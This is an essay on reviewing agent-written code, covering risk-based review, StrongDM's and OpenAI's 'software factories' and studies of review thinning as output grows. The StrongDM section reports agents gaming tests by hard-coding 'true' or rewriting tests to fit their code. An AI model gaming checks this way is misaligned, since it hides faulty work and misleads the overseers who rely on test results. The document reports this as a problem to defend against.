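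A team can also limit the damage from a wrong label. Rootly's *why we got rid of our small pr rule* describes merging significant features while they are switched off, then turning them on for the team, a few customers, 10% of customers and finally everyone. If something breaks at 10%, Rootly switches the feature off again. This works well for a new checkout page but less well for code that rewrites stored records, because switching the code off doesn't restore the old records.

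### Directing attention within a change

Salesforce, which makes business software, uses risk differently. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the company's code volume rose by about 30% and that PRs regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time people spent reviewing the largest PRs levelled off or fell, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with these PRs.

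Salesforce kept human review for every change and built a tool called Prizm that rearranges each one for the reviewer. Review tools normally list files one after another, so a reviewer may see a database edit, forty lines of settings and then the page that uses both. Prizm groups edits that serve the same purpose, even if they are far apart in the codebase. It draws on the original task and past defects, marks the riskier parts, and shows the reasons so the reviewer can check them. The analysis takes up to five minutes on a large pull request, so it runs before the review starts.

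Uber does something in between. Its review tool estimates the risk of each change and encourages reviewers to take extra care with the risky ones, according to Gergely Orosz.

Salesforce's approach still has a second person review every change, which makes it easier to combine with the second position, but it doesn't reduce the number of PRs to review. Appajodu and Boyapati publish no figures on whether reviewers found more defects or spent longer on large PRs afterwards, so we cannot yet tell whether a better view of a 1,000-line change leads anyone to read it.

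### When low-risk changes add up

Every system described so far assesses one change at a time. Houck worries that teams could gradually lose what they learn from review through decisions to skip it that each seem reasonable.

In the online shop, this might happen over a week. On Monday, an agent notices that refunds and sales have nearly identical rounding functions, and makes refunds use the one for sales. On Wednesday, another agent deletes the old refund function, which is now unused. On Friday, a third removes the option to round once per order, because only the deleted function used it. Each change is tidy, passes its tests and scores as low-risk. After all three, the shop can no longer round once per order, although nobody decided to remove that ability.

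In *knowledge bottleneck*, a programmer who blogs as hubreb describes something similar in a small team that was moving old code to a new language. After the team adopted AI review for all changes, the other developers gradually stopped reading code they hadn't written. The AI caught real bugs, but it reviewed each change in isolation, so it couldn't detect when several changes pulled the design in contradictory directions. Hubreb became aware of the problem because colleagues had stopped arguing about design. This is one person's account, and the AI reviewed every change, not just the low-risk ones.

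There is firmer evidence that code deteriorates when agents build on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs and then extend them in stages, each time with new requirements and no memory of the earlier conversation. "Erosion", the share of a program's complexity in its most tangled functions, rose in 77% of runs. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline. However, these stages added whole features, many of which would not have counted as low-risk at Meta.

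Supporters' partial answer is to measure the deterioration and have agents correct it. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, gave agents an automatic report after each edit that named any function above a complexity limit. On the same benchmark, this nearly eliminated erosion for all four models tested. For the model with the most erosion, it fell from about 70% to under 1%. Some of the improvement was cosmetic, because an agent can meet the limit by splitting one tangled function into several. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained once the researchers merged such pieces back together, though the code had 14% to 21% fewer branches overall. The feedback had no clear effect on whether the programs worked.

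So machines can probably keep unread code tidier than it would otherwise be. That doesn't help the shop, whose three changes all made the code simpler. Its problem is that no one understood them, which neither a complexity report nor an incident score can detect. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture long-term maintainability. They also say a network analysis found the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they don't present the analysis.

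Supporters can fairly reply that ordinary review has the same weakness. If three different colleagues had each approved one of the shop's changes, none of them would have seen the pattern either. Only someone who reads most of the changes to one part of the codebase would see it, and many teams had no such person before they started using agents.

A team could create that role without going back to reviewing everything. Once a month, the owner of the rounding code could read the combined difference between the current version and the last one a person had read. This would often be shorter than the separate changes, since later edits overwrite earlier ones, and it would show that an option had been removed. This reading would come too late to prevent an incident, but low-risk changes rarely cause those. Hubreb's team went further and now requires a person to read and be able to explain every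 change that the AI has approved, which gives up most of the time the fourth position was meant to save.

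## The fifth position: people need not read the code

Hubreb's team went back to reading everything. Supporters of the fifth position would judge a program by what it does and stop reading code altogether, including the payments and security changes that supporters of the fourth position would have a person read.

Programmers already leave most of the code they depend on unread. The engineers at the online shop have never read the code of their compiler, which translates their programs into instructions a processor can run, or of the library that prints customers' receipts. They trust both because they work. They could check an agent's tax fix in the same way, by buying something with a gift card, returning it and seeing whether the refund is correct. A computer can repeat that test thousands of times overnight, while a colleague needs an hour to read 300 lines and may still miss the error.

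*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest academic case for this position. It argues that an agent can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain errors that show up only when someone runs the program or traces data through it, and a person reading a list of edits does neither. Reviewers therefore approve what looks plausible, and review delays the work without giving the company the assurance it wanted. Monperrus answers concerns about design by arguing that reviewers mostly comment on style and small defects anyway, so a team should settle its architecture in design documents and separate architecture reviews.

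Monperrus ran no new experiment, and the proposal is milder than the title suggests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. This is close to the fourth position, and StrongDM and OpenAI have both gone further than Monperrus proposes.

### StrongDM's software factory

In July 2025, Justin McCarthy, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security software company StrongDM, started a three-person AI team with a rule against writing code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives a second rule, "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy adds that a software factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Over 250 working days, that is $250,000 per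 engineer.

The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents started to cheat. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true", or by rewriting the test to match its code. StrongDM responded by writing scenarios, each of which describes something a user does from start to finish. For the shop, a scenario might have a customer buy two items with a gift card, return one, and get back its price and the tax on it. McCarthy says StrongDM "often" stores scenarios outside the codebase, much as AI researchers hold back some data from a model to test it later. Some scenarios may still be kept inside it.

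Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run, so a plain pass or fail didn't suit it. The team has a language model judge each run, and defines a score called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed, across all scenarios.

Suppose the shop runs 20 scenarios ten times each, and 190 of the 200 runs look satisfactory, so its satisfaction is 95%. Several scenarios could be failing occasionally, or gift-card refunds could be failing every time while everything else works. The shop would need the score for each scenario to tell which. Even a high score could be misleading if whoever wrote the scenarios shares the engineer's mistaken idea of when to round tax, because runs that round it at the wrong point would still look satisfactory.

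To run scenarios in bulk, StrongDM built working imitations of six outside services, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. The real services limit how often a program may call them, and nobody can safely break them to see what happens. With the imitations, which StrongDM calls its Digital Twin Universe, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy says companies could always have built such copies but never found it worth the money until agents made them cheap. The danger is that a mistake in a copy could distort the results of every test that uses it.

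StrongDM's *Factory* lists what the team has made. CXDB stores the agents' working context, Attractor runs agents without a person at the keyboard, and StrongDM ID is an identity platform that handles logins. People specify what they want and correct faults at the level of the whole system. McCarthy gives no figures on defects or outages, so the account doesn't show how well the factory works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the development "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

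### OpenAI's agent-built product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a team that used the company's coding agent, Codex, to build a product with no hand-written code. A harness is everything around a model that helps it work, such as tools, instructions and automatic checks. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository had about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 PRs.

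Three engineers did most of this work, and the team had grown to seven by the time Lopopolo wrote in February. He reports 3.5 PRs per engineer per day, which fits 1,500 PRs if the team averaged about four people. He also estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the product by hand to compare.

The three engineers could hardly have read all the code. Reading a million lines once, at 300 lines an hour, takes more than 3,300 hours, and three engineers work about 2,600 hours in five months. Human review was optional. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised the changes until the reviewing agents approved them. It often merged the changes itself.

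The engineers chose what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked the results. When Codex failed, they asked what it lacked and had it build the missing piece. Their own testing soon became the bottleneck, so they let Codex start a private copy of the app for each change, click through it, and read its logs. Codex can now record a video of a bug, fix it, and record a second video of the app working.

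In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a later interview, Lopopolo describes a process less extreme than the "0% human review" in the headline. Nobody has to read the code, but some human review does happen, mostly after the merge. A person also starts each release, and a person must approve the app after a quick trial before it goes out to users.

According to the interview, Lopopolo was at first about ten times slower than he would have been by hand, and this lasted a month and a half. Output then rose from 3.5 PRs per engineer per day in December to between five and ten in January, after a new model came out. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reported in June that new hires were making the team faster within two weeks. Its figure of 70 PRs a week is presumably per engineer, because it would be a sharp slowdown for a team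 of seven.

### Where the understanding is supposed to go

Neither company thinks a team can do without understanding. They want it written down where agents can use it and software can enforce it.

| Where | What StrongDM or OpenAI keeps there | What the shop might keep there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications | Product descriptions, plans and logs of decisions | Round tax once per order, and refund what the customer paid |
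| Tests | Scenarios based on what users do | A gift-card purchase and partial return, every night |
| Architecture rules | Fixed layers, with automatic checks on which may use which | Only the tax code may round money |
| Monitoring | Logs and measurements that agents can search | An alert when tax collected drifts from the expected rate |

OpenAI's team first put everything in one long instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. Now Codex gets about 100 lines that point to a folder of documents, and another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. When a missing time limit on a network call set off an alert, Lopopolo had Codex fix it and write down that every network call needs a time limit. Review agents can then apply the rule to later changes.

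Verraes (2026), in *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, divides practitioners into two camps. One holds that tidy design exists for human readers and matters less now that agents have made code easy to change. The other thinks agents need clear structure too, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of code at once. OpenAI's experience supports the second view. Its seven engineers ended up with about 500 packages and the kind of strict layering that Lopopolo says teams usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers.

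But the documents haven't replaced people's own understanding. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the app without Lopopolo knowing. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what has changed. For seven people that comes to 26 hours a week, more than the 20 hours that the hypothetical team of eight spent reading code before it had agents. Böckeler's *Harness Engineering* concludes more modestly from OpenAI's account that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

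### Debt as leverage

Critics of unread code worry about cognitive debt. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar replies that people take on debt deliberately all the time. A family with a mortgage gets a house decades before it could pay cash, and investors call debt leverage because it multiplies gains as well as losses. Like Rahul Yadav on ADI Pod, Haldar thinks a start-up may be right to take on cognitive debt to move faster while it finds out what customers want.

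Haldar also argues that programmers have always made progress by forgetting. Nobody writing an app also keeps the operating system and the processor in mind. A useful abstraction lets people rely on what a part does without thinking about how it works, and they need that to understand anything large. The sensible aim is therefore to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand.

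Even so, Haldar does not say that teams can stop reading code now. Agents still make mistakes, so in most cases a team can't yet throw away the code and regenerate it from the specification, although Haldar thinks this is already possible for some kinds of app. In the meantime, people have to supervise work that is nearly always right, which they do badly, and automation has removed the practice that used to maintain their skills.

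The comparison with leverage is useful but understates the risk. A borrower knows the sum, rate and dates of a mortgage, but a team that hasn't read its code doesn't know how much work it has put off, and may have to do it all at once, during an outage. The shop can sensibly take that risk with a trial of gift subscriptions, because deleting the feature would also remove most of that work, but not with the code that charges cards, which it can't delete.

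Lopopolo bases his argument on an analogy with management, which Haldar doesn't rely on despite having managed engineers. Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who shouldn't be involved in the details of every PR and instead reads a sample to see where teams are struggling. Companies do work this way, and most executives couldn't read the code themselves.

The lead of 500 people, though, can find someone who knows the refund code, remembers last year's argument about rounding, and may object to a bad instruction. In a software factory, the lead can only ask an agent, which is limited to what the repository contains and what it can infer from that. OpenAI's written decisions narrow the difference, but only if someone recorded the relevant decision.

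### Is an agent like a compiler?

A compiler accepts a language with a published definition. If an engineer writes code that multiplies a price by 1.0825 and rounds to the nearest cent, the definition settles what the program must do, and any correct compiler will produce a program that does it. She can compile the same file tomorrow and get the same behaviour. (Most languages leave a few corner cases open, and careful programmers avoid them.)

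The instruction "Charge sales tax" settles far less. It leaves open when to round and how to handle refunds, so the agent has to choose, and it may choose differently next time. Those decisions then exist only in code that nobody reads. Some are harmless, as when OpenAI's team required Codex to check incoming data but let it choose how, and Codex picked a library that nobody had specified. But a choice about refunds would affect customers' money.

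The usual reply is that agents don't give the same answer every time. Willison quotes a commenter who points out that other engineers routinely build with unreliable parts. Designers of a production line expect human operators to make mistakes, so they measure the error rate, catch the errors and make them rarer. StrongDM's satisfaction score is an attempt to do the same. This is a good answer to the problem of repeatability, but it assumes that people know what the correct result looks like, as they do with a car door. An agent could round tax the same wrong way every time. Brier, in *After automation*, thinks the worst failure in agent-built software is a product that doesn't fit what its makers wanted, and rejects the factory metaphor for that reason.

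A team can write a fuller specification, as OpenAI did for Symphony, its system for running many agents at once. OpenAI shares Symphony as a specification that outsiders' own agents can build from. One agent wrote the specification from OpenAI's existing code, another built the system from the specification, and a third compared the two versions and corrected the text. They repeated this until building from the specification reliably reproduced the original. The method worked because each difference from the original showed what the specification had left out, but a team building something new has no original to compare against.

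The comparison with libraries has a different weakness. The shop can trust its receipt library without reading it because thousands of other companies use it and report its bugs, whereas only the shop uses the tax code its agent wrote. OpenAI's team has even given up some of the protection of other users' bug reports by having Codex rewrite small outside libraries. The rewritten code fits the product better and is easier for agents to inspect, but Lopopolo agreed with an interviewer's objection that the team would have to relearn other people's mistakes.

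### Do factories fail as they age?

*Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) describes a failed attempt to work without reading the code. Horthy runs HumanLayer, which develops ways of using agents in complex codebases. The company stopped reading its code in July 2025 and eventually hit a problem that prompting could not fix. Horthy says the site was down and users were angry while he dug through code he had stopped reading three months earlier. He thinks agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months of rapid change.

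He blames the way companies train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model tries to fix a real bug. The trainers undo any changes it made to the tests, run the old tests and a hidden new one, and reward the model if they all pass. They don't penalise tangled code, because bad design causes problems months later, when someone tries to change the code, and those problems are hard to trace back to one decision. If he is right, telling agents to review each other more harshly can only help up to a point.

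Horthy's argument also applies to StrongDM's scenarios. Like the training exercise, they test what the program does today and don't measure how hard it will be to change. A factory could have a satisfaction score of 99% even if each new feature took its agents longer than the last.

Horthy admits that he can't prove his broader claim, because no good benchmark measures whether a model keeps a codebase maintainable. The SlopCodeBench results point in the same direction, since agents' code grew more tangled in most runs. His own trial, though, used models from mid-2025. His impression from using newer ones is that they are much better at isolated tasks but not much better at keeping code in good order.

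Defenders treat deterioration as a fault in the factory that its builders can fix. Panchekha would read the records of what agents did, find out where they went wrong, and use every defect to improve the process. OpenAI's team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down rules for good code and set agents to continuously look for violations and repair them. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

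PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* offers a different remedy. The analytics company wants to give agents the usage data and complaints that a human engineer would consult. Whether a design is good depends on what the team will want next, and a ticket alone doesn't give an agent that information. The extra data might well help an agent guess which parts of the code will change, but it doesn't answer Horthy's complaint that training never taught the agent to take the next change into account. People at PostHog also still look at most of its agent-written code. Agents write about 70% of the company's PRs, and people at least skim 80% or more of those.

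A more drastic answer is to let the code deteriorate and have a better model rewrite everything. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* considers this and rejects it. It would be hard for the shop because its old code contains decisions that nobody wrote down, and last year's orders still need refunds under last year's rules. Lopopolo's team does something similar on a smaller scale, where it works better. If a person rejects a PR in Symphony, the system discards the whole attempt and starts again.

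OpenAI's codebase was five months old when Lopopolo described it, within the range where Horthy expects trouble to begin. About nine months in, Tessl reported that new hires were speeding up the team. This is mild evidence against a breakdown that early, though the report comes from the person who built the system. Lopopolo writes that OpenAI's team doesn't know how the architecture will hold together over years.

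### What kinds of software the examples cover

Both factories started in the summer of 2025 with new code and small teams. OpenAI's product is a desktop app with a cloud backend, and in February it had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. Because a person starts each release, a bad merge doesn't reach users immediately. Lopopolo agreed with his interviewers that the app doesn't need to be as reliable as infrastructure, and warned that his methods may not work in other codebases. His team also has no internal limits on model use, and few customers could afford to work that way.

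StrongDM ID is a more demanding example, since a bug in a login system can let the wrong person in. Most of the other products on StrongDM's list are tools for running agents. None of these examples is a bank's ledger or a ten-year-old codebase that both people and agents change. Huston thinks most teams are in that last situation, and compares it to self-driving cars sharing roads with human drivers.

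*Designing Software for Software Factories*, by an engineer at a company that sells software to large businesses, advises against starting even a new product as a software factory. Companies that sell to large businesses accept almost no risk to a running service, and adapting their existing code to suit agents would be a large migration. They could build new products separately, but the engineer expects this to be worthwhile only if those products don't share the old ones' compliance and stability risks.

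## Does human review hold up when output rises?

Four of the five positions rely on people to read at least some of the code, so they work only if people still read it properly when there is much more of it. Studies from 2026 suggest that reviewers can handle a moderate increase by spending more time on review, but comment on a much smaller share of changes when output triples. It is less clear how many extra defects get through, because the studies count only problems that somebody noticed and recorded.

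### Where one company's extra pull requests went

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, which took no part in the analysis.

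It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users of AI, so this method can't show whether AI caused it.

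Whatever caused the increase in PRs, the load on each reviewer about doubled, because the company's PRs grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to 1.5 times theirs. The share of PRs reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in PRs.

| What people did with the PR | Out of 100 PRs before | Out of 310 PRs in April 2026 |
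| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers don't seem to have become lazier. The number of PRs with a human comment rose by two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but silently approved twice as many PRs as before, so comments covered a much smaller share of the code. Even before the order, reviewers silently approved half of all PRs, so their comments didn't cover most of the code then either.

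A reviewer who approves a PR without commenting may still have paid attention to it. AI reviewers looked at 84% of PRs by the end of the study, up from about 19%, and they may have already raised the small points that people used to comment on, which could explain some of the silent approvals. Other PRs had no human review at all, in some cases because the company had begun sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval.

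The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its PRs through substantive review, which remained slower than before. Over 2025, the time from first commit to merge for the slowest tenth of merged PRs rose to about 66 hours or more, then fell in early 2026. For PRs with a substantive review, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the increase to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

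### Slower review at 655 firms

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used a much larger sample, found that reviews took longer and contained more comments after firms adopted agents. Reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The data come from customers of Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments, and combine GitHub activity with calendars and with tickets from Jira, a work-tracking tool. The paper compares firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using differences in when firms adopted them.

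The August version of the paper covered 718 firms. Woodruff summarises the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +44% |
| PRs | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
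| Jira tickets resolved | +13.7%, a borderline result |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Two days before publishing this summary, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a surge in code by rubber-stamping it. The paper changed Woodruff's mind. Woodruff now thinks that the typical firm responds "by reading harder" and that the slowdown is a safeguard working as intended.

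The labour estimates support the more modest conclusion that reviewers kept pace with the extra code but probably didn't read it much more closely. If firms put 43.4% more labour into reviewing 35.7% more PRs, labour per PR rose by only about 6%. The amount of code grew by 44%, so review labour per line hardly changed. Most of the longer wait for approval must therefore be time when nobody was reading, such as while the PR sat in a queue or the author revised it.

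According to Woodruff, firms relied on people already familiar with the code for 82.8% of reviews, which limits how much hiring can help.

The slowdown may also be recent. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, covering 500 companies, it said PRs were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. Chen and Stratton now attribute the review bottleneck specifically to agents, which many firms adopted after AI assistants. A company that had no review problem with assistants may therefore still have one with agents.

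### Thinner or fuller?

The size of the increase may explain part of the disagreement. Adopting agents raised PRs by about a third at the 655 firms. A team can review a third more by moving some hours from coding to review, but it can't triple its reviewing that way without giving up most of its other work. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference, though, because the single company's tripling is raw growth that includes new staff, while Chen and Stratton's method removes any growth that firms without agents also had. The closest equivalent in the single-company study is the average rise in a developer's PRs on adopting AI, which He and colleagues estimate at 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

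The company's history suggests that organisations may first put up with slow reviews and later skip more of them. Its PRs took longer to merge throughout 2025, much as at the 655 firms, and the wait shortened only as more PRs bypassed human review. Some of the 655 firms may do the same once they tire of waiting. This is a guess from one company's experience, but it fits what Meta did when its review queue grew.

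The company also had a target for the number of merged PRs, so holding up a PR slowed progress towards it. This could easily have encouraged silent approvals. But the target applied to everyone there from the same day, and AI review spread at about the same time, so the data can't show whether review would have declined without the target. Chen and Stratton's sample presumably includes firms with and without such targets.

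Neither sample is typical. He and colleagues studied a company that was unusually keen on AI and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest. Jellyfish's customers pay to measure their engineering work, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most. An average across 655 firms can also hide quite a few where review has collapsed.

The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose a team merges ten PRs with one comment each. A year later it merges another ten, but three get five comments each and seven get none. The average number of comments per PR has risen by 50%, while the share of PRs with any comment has fallen from 100% to 30%.

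Something like this may have happened at the company with the target. After the order, the average number of human comments per PR rose by roughly 40% or more, even though the share of PRs with a substantive review nearly halved. Some of the extra comments may be authors' replies to AI reviewers. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that review had become more thorough.

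Two other things can make human review look more thorough than it is. If a firm lets easy PRs skip review, the remaining ones are harder, so approval times and comments per review rise even if nobody reads more carefully. Comment counts can also include comments written by AI. AI reviewers wrote about half of all comments at the company, and He and colleagues had to remove them before counting. At the 655 firms, people still write most of the comments, but any AI comments included in the 38.6% increase would make the growth in human comments look larger than it is.

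Evidence from open-source projects mostly suggests that review is getting thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in repositories used for AI research, comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026, for both AI-written and other PRs. At the 655 firms, by contrast, comments per line seem to have risen by about 30%, if the averages in the table can be combined. People still reviewed about 80% of the open-source PRs that showed no sign of AI, but the rate fell below 30% for accounts that submit large numbers of PRs automatically.

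*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' PRs, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on the code, although the typical PR had not become smaller. Approval rates for human-written PRs in the same repositories fell over the period, so the projects had not simply become more lenient. The paper attributes the change to habituation, in which reviewers get used to approving and stop looking closely. Experienced reviewers might instead have learned, correctly, which agent PRs they could trust. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require checking whether the later approvals let through more bugs.

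Older data from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, also show slower review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros's 2025 figures for more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more PRs, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. The rise in bugs is small relative to the rise in PRs, and heavy users may have differed from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

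Almost all these studies report that review gets slower. Whether it also gets less thorough probably depends on how much output rises and whether the organisation lets PRs merge without human review.

### What reviewers report

In a survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company, 62% of respondents said it had been difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of review over the previous six weeks, and 18% said it hadn't. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. The survey found no clear rise in PRs being merged before a person who wanted to review them could do so. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study as an intern there.

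Respondents may also be reading code differently, as 71% agreed that their reviews now concentrate more on design and intent. This could be a sensible response to AI catching the small mistakes, but interviewees said they looked only at the broad outline because they had no time for the rest.

Pressure and fatigue both weaken review. Among respondents, 41% felt pressed to review faster at least half the time. 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for review than before, and 19% disagreed. A policy that requires people to read everything can do little about this loss of patience. One interviewee, whose employer wanted people to stay fully in control, said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

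Authors who don't understand their changes add to reviewers' work. One reviewer described trying to coach an agent through an author who only relayed messages, and the agent still got it wrong. The interviewees may give too bleak a picture, because the researchers chose most of them for their heavy review loads. In the wider survey, more people reported a fall than a rise in how often authors' changes fail to address their comments.

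AI review doesn't seem to have made the load manageable. 82% of respondents had used it themselves, and most thought it made their reviews faster and better. Yet people who had used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of PRs than those who hadn't, probably because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it. AI review also creates some work. At least half the time, more than half of respondents found its comments too long or complicated, and 46% worried that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves after relying on it.

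Many organisations rely on AI review anyway. In the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey, nearly half of respondents said coding agents review their own code.

Newman and colleagues asked respondents to mark the measures they had used or seen, then pick the two most helpful. The most popular choice was expecting authors to review their own PRs before submitting them, which supports the first position. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which shows roughly how often respondents who had used or seen a measure picked it.

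| Measure | Used or seen it | Picked it | Picked, as a share of those who knew it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect self-review before submission | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge of the codebase | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Require PRs to be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% | 37% |
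| Block PRs that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Offer review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Self-review leads partly because so many people have come across it. Training sessions and statements of intent did better relative to the number of people who knew them. This comparison is also rough, since someone who had seen only two measures had little choice. Adding reviewing hours did poorly, which is discouraging for teams that hope to solve the problem that way.

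These are opinions about what helped, and nobody checked whether the measures reduced defects or saved time. The researchers also recruited people who had recently commented on pull requests, and reviewers have a reason to like a measure that moves work from them to code authors, even if it saves the company no time overall.

### From code written to software released

If people can't check code as fast as agents write it, companies' software releases should grow more slowly than the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found such a gap in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed about 100,000 developers from writing code to releasing it between 2022 and 2026. They combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records, according to Quartz (2026).

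Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the May version, gives increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in PRs and 20% in releases for agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September article for MIT Sloan, reports increases of up to 180% in coding activity across all the tools and 30% in releases.

Review can explain only part of this gap. In the May figures, developers wrote 8.4 times as much code but opened only 1.65 times as many PRs, so most of the gap arose before review. They may have discarded much of the code or put more of it into each PR. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how much software a project ships, because a project that releases once a month can put three times as many changes into each release.

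Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI can stand in for the remaining human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. In the standard formula, 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of −3. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally,

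output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the AI input while people do the same amount of work raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and adding more makes almost no difference. The equal weights are only illustrative, but output reaches a ceiling with any choice of weights. "Human effort" here includes everything people do on the way to a release, so the estimate doesn't show how much a company would gain from faster review alone.

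Chen and Stratton's simulation does vary the speed of review. If review continues at its present pace, output grows 58% by 2031, compared with 341% if review speeds up, and then levels off. These are projections from a model, and coding agents could change a lot in five years. A company that sped up review by not reading the code couldn't expect the higher figure unless the unread code worked as well as the rest.

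Faster review might not give customers much they want, either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. According to Huxiu, most of the additional apps had almost no users.

### What reverts and bug reports miss

Neither of the two large studies found a rise in recorded defects. At the company that doubled its output, the share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly. At the 655 firms, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly while the amount of code grew by 44%, so bug reports per line may have fallen by about 30%. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before.

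The revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose the online shop used to merge 100 PRs a month and revert two of them. It now merges 300 and reverts five. The rate has dropped from 2% to 1.7%, but the shop has to undo more than twice as many bad changes. Similarly, He and colleagues estimate that with heavy AI use, reverts per developer rose by about 40% while PRs rose by about 80%.

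People also revert a change only if they find the problem soon and can undo it cleanly. Once other changes depend on it, they usually write a fix. He and colleagues therefore checked whether authors opened more bug fixes in the week or two after an AI-written PR merged. They did, but their PRs for new features increased by about the same amount, which suggests that they were busier in general. The check couldn't show whether a fix was related to the earlier PR, and it would miss a problem that took a month to appear.

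Less reassuringly, the same study found that with heavy AI use, a developer's bug-fix PRs rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all PRs rose to 1.8 times. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs they had never had time for or repairing new ones that agents had introduced. Some of the rise may come from AI tools giving PRs clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

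Bug reports depend on someone running into a bug and reporting it. Code that nobody uses gets no reports, and an engineer who can ask an agent for a quick fix may do so without filing a ticket. Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton have no data on production incidents, so a bug that misaligned a button and one that took down the checkout page could each count as one report. A result of "no significant change" also doesn't rule out a small increase that the data couldn't detect.

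At the company with the target, most of the AI-written code was also less than six months old when the study ended in April 2026. The AI-written share of PRs there had risen fastest after November 2025 and reached about 90% by then.

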